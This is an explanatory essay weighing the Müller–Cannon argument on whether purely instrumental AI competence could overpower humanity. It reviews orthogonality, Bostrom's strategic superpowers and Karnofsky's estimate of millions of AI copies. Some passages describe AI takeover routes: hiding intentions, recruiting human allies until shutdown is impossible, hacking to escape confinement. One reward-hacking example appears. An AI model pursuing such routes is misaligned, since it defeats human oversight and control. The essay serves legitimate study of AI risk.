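# Whether purely instrumental competence suffices to overpower humanity

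## What is purely instrumental competence?

Purely instrumental competence is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to a goal, without any capacity to judge whether the goal is worth having. A chess program has this skill only in chess. It can search for moves that lead to checkmate but can't judge whether winning matters. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think a machine that far surpassed humans in this kind of skill in nearly every field could take control of the world from them. But the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this would require a wider intelligence, one that could also question its goals.

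The disagreement is hard to follow without definitions, partly because people on both sides use "intelligence" and "judgment" to mean several different things.

### Goals, and intelligence as success in reaching them

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot or a company. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because doing so helps it reach a final goal. Häggström (2021) compares instrumental goals to stepping stones in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. For example, a woman might save money for a flight to see her sister. If her sister moves in next door, the woman no longer has that reason to save, but she still wants her sister's company.

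The idea that intelligence is about choosing means to an end goes back at least to Aristotle, whom computer scientist Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) quotes as writing that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." AI researchers adopted this idea. Russell's earlier book, *Human Compatible* (2019), calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. By that measure, even the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a little intelligence, since it swims in longer stretches when it senses rising glucose.

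In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and summarized them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their formal version, the agent receives a reward, a number that signals how good its present situation is, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two coins, the player guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, a cleverer player keeps count, notices the bias, and changes its guess. The player learns only how to win more coins, while the environment determines what counts as winning.

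Russell uses the term "standard model" for building machines to pursue objectives that people choose. People "feed objectives into them, and off they go." Müller and Cannon call the corresponding ability instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on that goal. They contrast it with general intelligence, which they define as human-like intelligence, including the ability to reflect on goals.

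Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not show that purely instrumental competence suffices to overpower humanity, because it leaves open which capacities an agent needs in order to succeed. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities produce success, and they deliberately do not list those capacities. If an agent needs to question its goals to do well across a wide range of environments, an agent that cannot do so would score badly on their measure.

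### Choosing by expected utility

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, gives an exact form to the idea of serving a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A in this way:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o given A) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent prefers it. Σ means adding up the products over all possible outcomes. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. In the encyclopedia's account, preferences among outcomes are non-instrumental and preferences among acts are instrumental. This is the same distinction as the one between final and instrumental goals.

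Suppose an agent's only final goal is paperclips, and each paperclip counts as one unit of utility. It can rent a small machine, which has a 90% chance of making 100 paperclips, or build a factory, which has a 20% chance of making 10,000. If the plan it chooses fails, it gets none.

- Small machine: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- Factory: 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 2,000

So the agent builds the factory, even though the factory will probably fail. It would prefer the factory unless the chance of success fell below 0.9%. Getting this right can take a lot of skill, because the agent isn't given the probabilities, and in a world of suppliers, inspectors and competitors, most of the work is estimating them. But the agent only judges plans and never considers whether paperclips matter.

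Agents with the same forecasts but different utilities can make different choices. An agent that wants as few paperclips as possible gets an expected utility of −90 from the small machine and −2,000 from the factory, so if it has to pick one, it picks the small machine. A third agent likes paperclips but cares less about each additional one, so its utility grows with the logarithm of the number it has. Its expected utility is about 1.8 for the small machine and 0.8 for the factory (using the base-10 logarithm of the number of paperclips plus one), so it picks the safer small machine. All three agents are equally good at forecasting and arithmetic, and the formula has no term for comparing their utility functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, this kind of decision theory is a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which values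 are appropriate.

An agent can maximize expected utility without calculating it. In Russell's example, a cyclist with no brakes has to hit either one wall at ten miles an hour or another, farther downhill, at twenty. A cyclist who chooses the slower crash maximizes expected utility, very likely without doing any arithmetic. This matters for AI because many systems, including neural networks, have no separate component identifiable as a utility function.

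### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, go together with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

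Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" in the thesis covers some real exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version that excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use.

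Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goal no efficient agent with that goal could exist in the real world, and therefore that a determined human society would fail to design one even with a million years and enormous resources. That seems a lot to claim. An earlier version of the paper, *General purpose intelligence*, repeats an online commentator's question about how strong a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works well against the idea that improving a single skill will eventually produce morality, but less well against Müller and Cannon, who are thinking of a machine that can consider far more than chess.

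The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have. It does not require that the agent be unable to examine them. A sand-counter might reflect on its final goal and keep it, for instance because changing the goal would leave fewer grains counted. An agent with purely instrumental competence, by contrast, cannot really examine its goals. Bostrom allows for such agents too. He borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit the example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner, and that systems that fall short of full rationality might still be very powerful. The orthogonality thesis alone is not enough to support this last claim.

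### Four kinds of evaluative judgment

The claim that a machine without evaluative judgment could never outwit humanity depends heavily on which activity "evaluative judgment" means. It could mean at least four, and the paperclip agent can illustrate each of them.

- Judging means is ranking plans and situations by how well they serve a goal already given. The agent does this when it prefers the factory to the small machine.
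- Judging evidence is ranking hypotheses, experiments and lines of inquiry by how well they lead to knowledge. When the machines jam, the agent works out that a test of the wire will reveal more than a test of the motor.
- Modeling others' values is representing what other agents care about well enough to predict or influence them, whether or not one cares about it too. The agent foresees that the town will welcome a factory that hires local people and fight one that fouls the river.
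- Judging ends is asking whether one's own final goals are worth having, in a way that can change them. The agent would be doing this if it wondered whether a world with more paperclips is any better, and could stop making them because of the answer.

A purely instrumental agent lacks only the capacity to judge ends, and its remaining abilities are easy to underrate. It can often give up instrumental goals. For example, it will drop a plan to build a factory if the plan looks hopeless. Häggström calls the ability to work out which instrumental goals to pursue a hallmark of intelligence.

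A purely instrumental agent can also understand and use moral language. Häggström distinguishes being able to think about whether a statement is true from being able to conclude that it is. An agent might understand the statement that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, predict which people will act on it, and write a decent essay defending it, without changing its own final goal. It would then be modeling others' values. It would be judging ends only if its moral thinking could change that goal.

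Some thoughts are harder to classify as instrumental or not. Müller and Cannon list several thoughts that a purely instrumental Go-playing machine supposedly could not have, including that stabbing a human hurts, so one should avoid it, other things being equal. An agent that models people can know that stabbing hurts them. It could also have an instrumental reason to avoid stabbing them, since a stabbing brings the police. But the qualification "other things being equal" suggests that Müller and Cannon mean a reason that holds even when the police won't come.

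Much of the dispute is about whether an agent that cannot judge ends could still be very good at judging means, judging evidence and modeling others' values. If these abilities depend on judging ends, so that nobody could plan over decades or win people's trust without some sense of what is worth wanting, then purely instrumental competence will stay well below the level at which it threatens anyone. If they don't, being unable to judge ends may not disadvantage the agent in a struggle for power.

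Choosing a definition cannot settle what purely instrumental competence is. Häggström finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and so regards all intelligence as instrumental. *Architectural Wisdom (2026)*, a proposed framework for governing AI systems, distinguishes intelligence, which "accepts a goal and optimizes within it," from "wisdom," which questions goals. It supports this distinction partly with the orthogonality thesis, but that support will not persuade a reader who doubts that the thesis holds for the kind of intelligence that matters here.

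### Overpowering humanity

Overpowering humanity means taking lasting control of its future despite human resistance, whether or not people survive. Russell describes power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Bostrom describes a "decisive advantage" that would let a single agent shape the future of life from Earth according to its own preferences.

Overpowering humanity is a demanding standard, and it is different from doing terrible harm. A machine that wrecked a continent's electricity supply until engineers shut it down would not have overpowered humanity, but one that permanently blocked every attempt to change course would have, even if it kept everyone fed and healthy. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They doubt that it could escape human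 control in the way that the usual argument for extinction risk assumes.

The question is also whether such a machine could overpower humanity if it existed and tried to. Whether anyone will build one and whether it would try to take power are separate questions. On the first, Bostrom says that his thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. On the second, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but thinks the claim may predict rather little unless we know what the agent wants or the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

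### A limit on the evidence from language models

Existing AI systems are difficult to use as evidence about purely instrumental competence because of where they learned their skills. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn statistical patterns from huge quantities of human writing, which is full of judgments about ends. In it, people regret their careers, argue about what makes a life good, and dismiss some discoveries as trivial while celebrating others. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values from these texts along with human knowledge, and that the values help them focus on what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them.

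If a language model plans a year of work for a company, or talks an angry customer into staying, that success does not by itself show what an agent without the capacity to judge ends could do. Planning and persuasion may not need that capacity, or the model may have done well because it could draw on the writing of millions of people who have it. It is hard to see how anyone could remove the judgments from the training text and keep the knowledge.

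Heylighen's argument does not show that the models can judge ends, either. In his account, they have no goals of their own and take them from users' prompts. They may therefore have absorbed something closer to an excellent model of other people's values than to a capacity for revising a final goal.

Game-playing programs avoid the problem of human text, but their competence is narrow. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without drawing on human opinions. Müller and Cannon are willing to call such programs superintelligent at what they do, but they also point out that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like.

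## Why might such competence fall short?

Scholarly criticism of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity is surprisingly rare. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that skeptics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. They name a paper by Müller and Cannon, published online in *Ratio* in 2021, as an exception. Müller and Cannon examine what they regard as the standard argument for existential risk, by which they mean a risk of human extinction. They find no version in which the premises are true and the conclusion follows, but they do not try to show that AI is safe.

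### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument like this:

- Premise 1: People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: An agent could have any goal, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and humans would soon be far behind. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the argument needs because a superintelligence that had to be ethical would presumably not wipe anyone out.

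Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but they object that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in two different senses. The following argument has the same fault: a feather is light, and what is light can't be dark, so a feather can't be dark. Each premise is true in a different sense of "light," but the conclusion is false, since crows have black feathers.

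Müller and Cannon take the first premise to be about general intelligence. Writers on the singularity usually explain superintelligence as an extension of human intelligence. Bostrom, for instance, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, since a search for good plans can serve any goal. They also mention AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent that cannot revise its reward function. This restriction may be more a habit of theorists than a necessity. They quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds that decision theorists have almost completely neglected the possibility of updating a utility function, although the formal theory doesn't forbid it.

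This reading of the first premise is debatable. Bostrom defines superintelligence by its performance, and adds that the definition doesn't commit him to any view of how a superintelligence works inside. A machine might outperform people at writing moral philosophy by modeling others' values extremely well, but that wouldn't show that it could also judge ends.

### Two attempts at a repair

The obvious repair is to give "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. Müller and Cannon try this with each meaning in turn.

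If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis has to hold for agents that can reflect on their goals, and Müller and Cannon doubt that it does. A woman whose parents taught her to live for counting sand could come to question that goal and give it up, and a far more intelligent machine could presumably do the same. Müller and Cannon point out that humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is their reply to the suggestions that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would never revise a goal as a result, or that they would revise it and go on acting as before.

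But this shows only that some intelligent agents revise their goals, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that there could be others that don't. To rule those out, Müller and Cannon would have to show that intelligence pushes nearly every possible agent toward revision, and one species that sometimes revises its goals is weak evidence for that. They also say the thesis needs "very substantial new arguments" before it becomes credible for general intelligence, so they may mean to shift the burden of proof more than to refute the thesis.

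If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis holds, and the argument depends on whether a superintelligent instrumental agent would escape human control. Müller and Cannon grant that such an agent is possible, though with a misgiving, since so much skill at reaching goals would seem to require an understanding of other agents, including their intentions and ethical reflection. They also grant that it could do great damage, but deny that it would be an existential risk.

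Their reason concerns frames, the sets of considerations that an agent treats as relevant to a problem. A program that considers only moves on a chessboard threatens nobody, however good its moves. It becomes dangerous if it starts to consider the electricity supply, its opponents' psychology and its own survival. People who tell stories of AI catastrophe always include such a change and describe it as more instrumental reasoning. Müller and Cannon think it takes a wider ability to work out what the problem is, which a general needs and a foot soldier doesn't. They ask why an AI that can do this would stop short of realizing that its goals deserve reflection too, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

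A defender of the standard argument could say that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a superintelligence has both. Müller and Cannon find this plausible but don't think it helps, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of the agent's instrumental part, while the singularity claim is about the whole agent. Bookkeeping skill, for example, can serve an honest business or a fraud equally well, but a particular bookkeeper may have scruples that stop her from working for a fraud. Their logic is right, but it makes the standard argument fail only if the rest of a general intelligence really controls what the instrumental part does, and if the instrumental part couldn't do the damage alone.

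Müller and Cannon also consider two further assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so even a general intelligence would have nothing to learn from reflection. They object that people who warn of existential risk neither state nor defend this assumption. The second is that an agent might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to act otherwise. They ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But an agent without moral motivation can still have other motivations, since the paperclip agent may not care about right and wrong but still wants paperclips.

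### The argument in three steps

Müller and Cannon never set out their case against purely instrumental competence as a numbered argument. What follows is a reconstruction of the part that bears on overpowering humanity:

1. Overpowering humanity requires an ability to redefine problems.
2. Whatever gives an agent that ability also allows it to judge ends.
3. An agent that can judge its ends would not stay bound to a destructive one.

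The first two steps alone imply that purely instrumental competence falls short. An agent that can't judge ends couldn't redefine problems either, and so couldn't overpower humanity. Step 3 is about an agent that can judge its ends and might therefore have the power to take over. Even if Müller and Cannon are right about purely instrumental competence, AI could still seriously endanger humanity if step 3 is false.

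Step 3 also goes furthest beyond their own words. They expect a superintelligence to reflect on its goals, but they don't promise that the result would be good for people. They even say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view.

Critics have objected to each step. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini challenge step 1 in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that the worry about AI seizing power depends on great capability at tasks useful for gaining power, such as running misinformation campaigns or developing weapons, and not on a unified general intelligence. The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise finds it plausible that superiority in some strategically important domains would be enough. These objections don't fully refute step 1, since deciding which task to do next may be one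 of the useful tasks.

One can dispute step 2 by arguing that a fixed goal can give an agent enough reason to look at its problem differently. One can also argue that an agent can plan over decades, manipulate people and do science merely by judging means, judging evidence and modeling others' values. If so, an agent could have everything it needs for a struggle with humanity and still be unable to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

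Some support for step 2 comes from outside Müller and Cannon's paper. Heylighen argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence comes with values built in. But an agent can have values without being able to question them. Hunger affects what a rat learns about a maze without the rat having to ask whether food is worth having. So even if every intelligent agent must care about something, step 2 needs a further argument.

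The training of AI systems gives some evidence on the other side. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards for its behavior, and developers adjust it to earn more. Bales and colleagues describe a program that its designers meant to win a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning. Dung takes cases like this to show that skill in such systems is independent of the goal, since developers can train a program to excel at earning almost any reward. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. That is a large gap in the evidence, because Müller and Cannon readily accept that a program can be brilliant at a game without questioning it.

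Against step 3, Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but sees no reason to expect that it would want to change it. If its goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips. Other critics of this step grant that an agent might revise its goal but deny that the new one would have to be moral. Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever going through the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. These people had general intelligence by any ordinary standard, so it is hard to see why an AI with general intelligence couldn't be like them. The historical cases don't count against step 2, though, because a tyrant who never questions his aims may still be able to.

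Dung's objection also doesn't refute the first two steps, since the superintelligence in it has a capacity that a purely instrumental agent lacks. But it raises an awkward question for Müller and Cannon. If an agent would never change its goal after reflecting on it, how could losing the capacity to reflect make it less powerful? They would have to answer that the agent also uses this capacity for other things, such as redefining problems, which brings them back to step 2.

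### Is all intelligence instrumental?

Häggström tries to remove the ambiguity in "intelligence" by rejecting one of its two meanings. He sums up Müller and Cannon's case in three claims: general intelligence includes skills that are not instrumental, those skills make the agent worse at achieving its goals, and so the AI never turns the world into paperclips. He rejects the first claim. In his examples, a superintelligent paperclip maker does all its reasoning for the sake of paperclips, even when a more powerful AI threatens it and it decides to give up its goal. He sees no need for a second kind of intelligence until someone identifies an aspect of intelligence that serves no goal. If he is right, "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises.

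He also gives a short argument that instrumental intelligence is enough for catastrophe. Such intelligence is by definition skill at achieving goals, so an AI with enough of it could fill the world with paperclips.

The claim that a sufficiently competent agent could overpower humanity is trivially true, because "sufficiently" just means competent enough to do it. Like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the claim leaves open whether an agent with no capacity to judge its ends could ever become that competent.

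Calling all intelligence instrumental has much the same problem. Suppose Müller and Cannon accept Häggström's vocabulary. The ability to judge ends, if it is part of intelligence, then counts as instrumental, but they can still ask whether an agent without it could overpower humanity. Häggström's superintelligence doesn't help answer this, because he holds that a superintelligence must by definition be able to reflect on its final goals. He expects only that it would rarely change them. He therefore mostly attacks step 3, and he avoids the question of purely instrumental competence by including the disputed capacity in his definition.

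His summary is also a little unfair to the other half of Müller and Cannon's case. He presents the extra skills only as a handicap, because they might lead the agent to abandon its goal. Müller and Cannon also think an agent without them is worse off, since it can't get out of its frame.

It is reasonable to ask for an example, and Müller and Cannon don't really give one. When a plan is failing because an agent has misunderstood its situation, a better understanding serves the agent's goal, so even a purely instrumental agent has reason to look for one. Müller and Cannon would need to show that it couldn't do so without also becoming able to question the goal. Their only argument is that they see no natural place for a boundary between the two. But an arbitrary boundary can still exist, particularly in a machine that somebody designed. They allow that there may be technical ways to build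 a "middle way" between strictly instrumental intelligence and unlimited consideration of goals, but they don't pursue the idea.

### What the authors conceded

Müller and Cannon shared their paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, and invited criticism. Müller, who comments there as VCM, told readers that the paper does not deny that AI is an existential risk. He and Cannon had looked for a sound argument and failed to find one. They end the paper by warning that they could be wrong and that, with so much at stake, the risk is worth investigating.

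One reader suggested that an instrumental superintelligence could modify itself to reach its goal better and so set off an intelligence explosion. Müller replied that such intelligence would be "very limited." He added that an AI seems to need a fairly high degree of generality to be an existential risk, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality.

Müller's argument requires that any agent general enough to overpower humanity is also general enough to judge its ends. He gives no independent reason to believe this. If judging ends takes more generality, some agents will be able to overpower humanity without being able to judge their ends. It also isn't clear that generality can be measured on a single scale. Müller and Cannon say in their paper that intelligence probably doesn't vary along just one dimension. If so, an agent might be far ahead of humans at planning and research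 but unable to judge ends at all.

In another comment, Müller says that the orthogonality thesis, as he and Cannon interpret it, implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. Few defenders of the thesis would recognize this as their view. Dung reads the thesis as separating intelligence from final goals, so that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone and not care about the answers. On that reading, an AI's ability to reflect is no objection to the thesis, and the first repair is more defensible than Müller and Cannon think.

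Müller also admitted that they have no theory of how goals relate to one another, and he said an agent might need to keep some goal fixed to judge anything at all. A man who gives up a career for his children's sake, for example, is judging one goal by another that he keeps. If all judgment works like this, reflection on ends always serves some end that the agent isn't questioning at the time. That would help Häggström, because it makes such reflection seem rather instrumental.

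Müller's most important concession is about the word "would" in the first premise. A reader objected that most people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligence *could* be out of human control. Müller confirmed that he and Cannon had meant "definitely out of human control," but granted that the argument may not require this and would then have a different shape. The weaker premise is much easier to defend, and it is enough for a conclusion about risk. To deny that risk, Müller and Cannon would have to show more than that an instrumental agent would probably stay under control, or that an agent able to judge its ends would usually give up a destructive one. Häggström similarly argues that uncertainty about whether reflection would make an AI moral lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. He doesn't consider the remaining risk tiny, and in 2021 he put the chance of an AI-related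 existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10%.

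## What would an AI need in order to overpower humanity?

Müller and Cannon hold that no agent could overpower humanity without an ability to redefine problems. Other writers have listed the abilities they think a takeover would require, and their lists don't include judging ends. This is only weak evidence against Müller and Cannon, because a listed ability might depend on an unlisted one. But each listed ability can be checked for such a dependence.

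### Skills that bring power

The best-known list comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which names six strategically important tasks.

| Task | Skills it takes | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying intelligence | AI programming, research on improving minds | A more capable system |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, victory over intelligent opponents |
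| Social manipulation | Modeling people, persuasion | Human helpers, influence over organizations and states |
| Hacking | Finding and using security flaws | Computing power, money, escape from confinement |
| Technology research | Designing and modeling new technologies | Military force, surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work | Wealth, which buys influence and equipment |

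According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom calls skill at one of these tasks a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. Being better than the world's best hacker, for example, isn't enough.

An AI wouldn't have to start with all six superpowers. Bostrom thinks a system with a superpower in AI research could use it to acquire the others, and that a good enough strategist could find a way to get its intelligence increased, for instance by attracting human programmers' attention. He is less sure about an AI that is good only at engineering. To produce working technology, it might also have to understand what its users are asking for, foresee how a design will behave outside the laboratory, deal with unexpected faults and get hold of materials. This is close to Müller and Cannon's view that power requires a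 broad range of abilities. But all these abilities seem to consist of judging means, judging evidence and modeling others' values, none of which seems to require asking whether a goal is worth pursuing.

Bostrom calls an agent "wise" if it is patient and alert to existential risks. This definition leaves out judging ends, so the paperclip agent could be wise. Bostrom argues that a wise agent without opponents would need only fairly modest abilities to eventually spread through much of the accessible universe, since it could take its time and acquire whatever it lacked. But humans would be opponents, and Bostrom says that an agent's influence then also depends on how its abilities compare with those of its rivals.

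The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for less than a superpower. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world.
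- Strategic awareness, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes it, means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

These conditions are fairly modest. Several smaller systems working together can meet them, and the planner needn't maximize expected utility or contain an explicit statement of its objective. Carlsmith's standard example of planning is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. He doesn't think a system needs to be a superintelligence, or even human-level AI, for its pursuit of power to be worth taking seriously. But he offers the conditions more as necessary than as sufficient for danger, and says he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both. He deliberately includes weaker systems that might not be very threatening, so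 an AI could meet all three conditions and still fail if it tried to overpower humanity.

Müller and Cannon would probably object that the third condition assumes a wide frame. A program that schedules deliveries might have accurate information about who controls the electricity grid and never connect it with its deliveries. Carlsmith's definition requires the AI to plan with a model that includes this knowledge, but it doesn't explain how an agent comes to treat power as relevant to its goal.

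### Superiority in a few fields

Drawing on Carlsmith, Dung suggests in a footnote that an AI could win by being superior only in some strategically important domains, but he doesn't argue for this there. A takeover story that Bostrom borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the suggestion some support. In the story, only the AI's scientific research goes beyond what humans can do. Its plan is one that a human thought of, and it needs only the kind of persuasion that swindlers use successfully every day. So one extraordinary skill might be enough if the AI's other skills were ordinary.

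It probably matters which skill is extraordinary. In the discussion under the reading guide, one participant worried about an AI that was superhuman only at trading shares, because it could collect a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets rather than tolerate that, and would make anyone who wanted shares turn up in person and sign for them on paper. This is a good reply, because money is useful only while other people honor it, and the trading AI would need to foresee that they might stop. Dung's suggestion is therefore more plausible for an AI that can also plan and understand people about as well as a capable human does.

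### Strength in numbers

An AI no smarter than people might still overpower them by outnumbering them, as Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He reasons that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can then use the same computers to run a huge number of copies.

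The usual unit for such estimates is the FLOP, a single operation of arithmetic. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy then needs 10^14 FLOP per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI would be enough to run 300 million copies of it for a year each. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. Each could have the skills of a highly paid scientist or programmer, and together they could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same equipment. Karnofsky compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

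The training figure of 10^30 FLOP is far beyond anyone's present computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running its models in 2025. These could do about 10^25 FLOP a day, so they would need some 270 years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI put all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s. At the same rate per chip, 16 million would need about eight years.

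But the number of copies doesn't really depend on the size of the training run. It depends on how much computing exists and how much each copy uses. Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP per second comes to about 8.6 × 10^18 a day, which gives these totals:

| Computers | FLOP per day | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, for running models, 2025 | 10^25 | 1.2 million |
| All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 39 million |
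| The same after tripling once | 10^27 | 116 million |
| The same after tripling twice | 3 × 10^27 | 347 million |

Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. If that continued through 2027, the world would have enough for Karnofsky's 300 million copies around the end of that year, although Epoch AI warns that such growth may soon become too expensive to sustain. However, Karnofsky imagines one developer with this many copies, whereas the table counts every AI chip on Earth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was probably the largest user among the leading AI developers at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly a ninth of the world's total.

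How much computing power each copy needs is much less certain than the number of chips. Epoch AI tried to estimate this by comparing the amount of text OpenAI's models produce with how fast people think, and with how much text the models need for tasks that take a person a known time. It estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. When it instead assumed that matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the same computers gave only about 100,000 workers. There may also be fewer copies at first, because models now often do better on hard problems by computing for longer, which could make the first system to match top human experts very expensive to run.

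Speed could make up for some of this. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Together, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. But faster thinking doesn't speed up all work, since a chemist, for example, still has to wait for a reaction to finish.

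By a crude measure, AI workers already outnumber people in at least one workplace. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. These agents could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Other organizations were further behind. Among their active users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

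These figures show that people will put large numbers of agents to work, but not that the agents could act together against the people who started them. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, since he is asking only whether they would succeed. To explain why people wouldn't switch off the computers, he says the AIs could conceal their intentions and win human allies until they had computers that nobody could easily shut down. That takes patience and a good understanding of people, so even a large number of AIs would need strategy.

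Having many copies also doesn't solve the problem that Müller and Cannon raise. Karnofsky's copies can do more or less any intellectual task a human can do from a computer. If an AI couldn't reach that level without being able to judge ends, there would be no purely instrumental AI at that level to copy. And if the original agent can't get out of its frame, all 300 million copies will be stuck in the same one. The argument from numbers lowers the skill needed from superhuman to human, but it assumes that a machine can have human-level skill in nearly everything.

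### Losing control without a takeover

Everything so far assumes an AI that is trying to overpower humanity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control of their future even if no AI plans to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can influence an institution by voting or complaining, but also by threatening to stop working for it.

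If AI does more and more of people's work, and does it better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it instead got most of its revenue from automated companies, and machines did most of its policing, it could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. People's loss of influence in one area can also speed up their loss of influence in another, for example when automated companies use their wealth to influence laws. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it, because a company or country that refuses to automate will fall behind its competitors.

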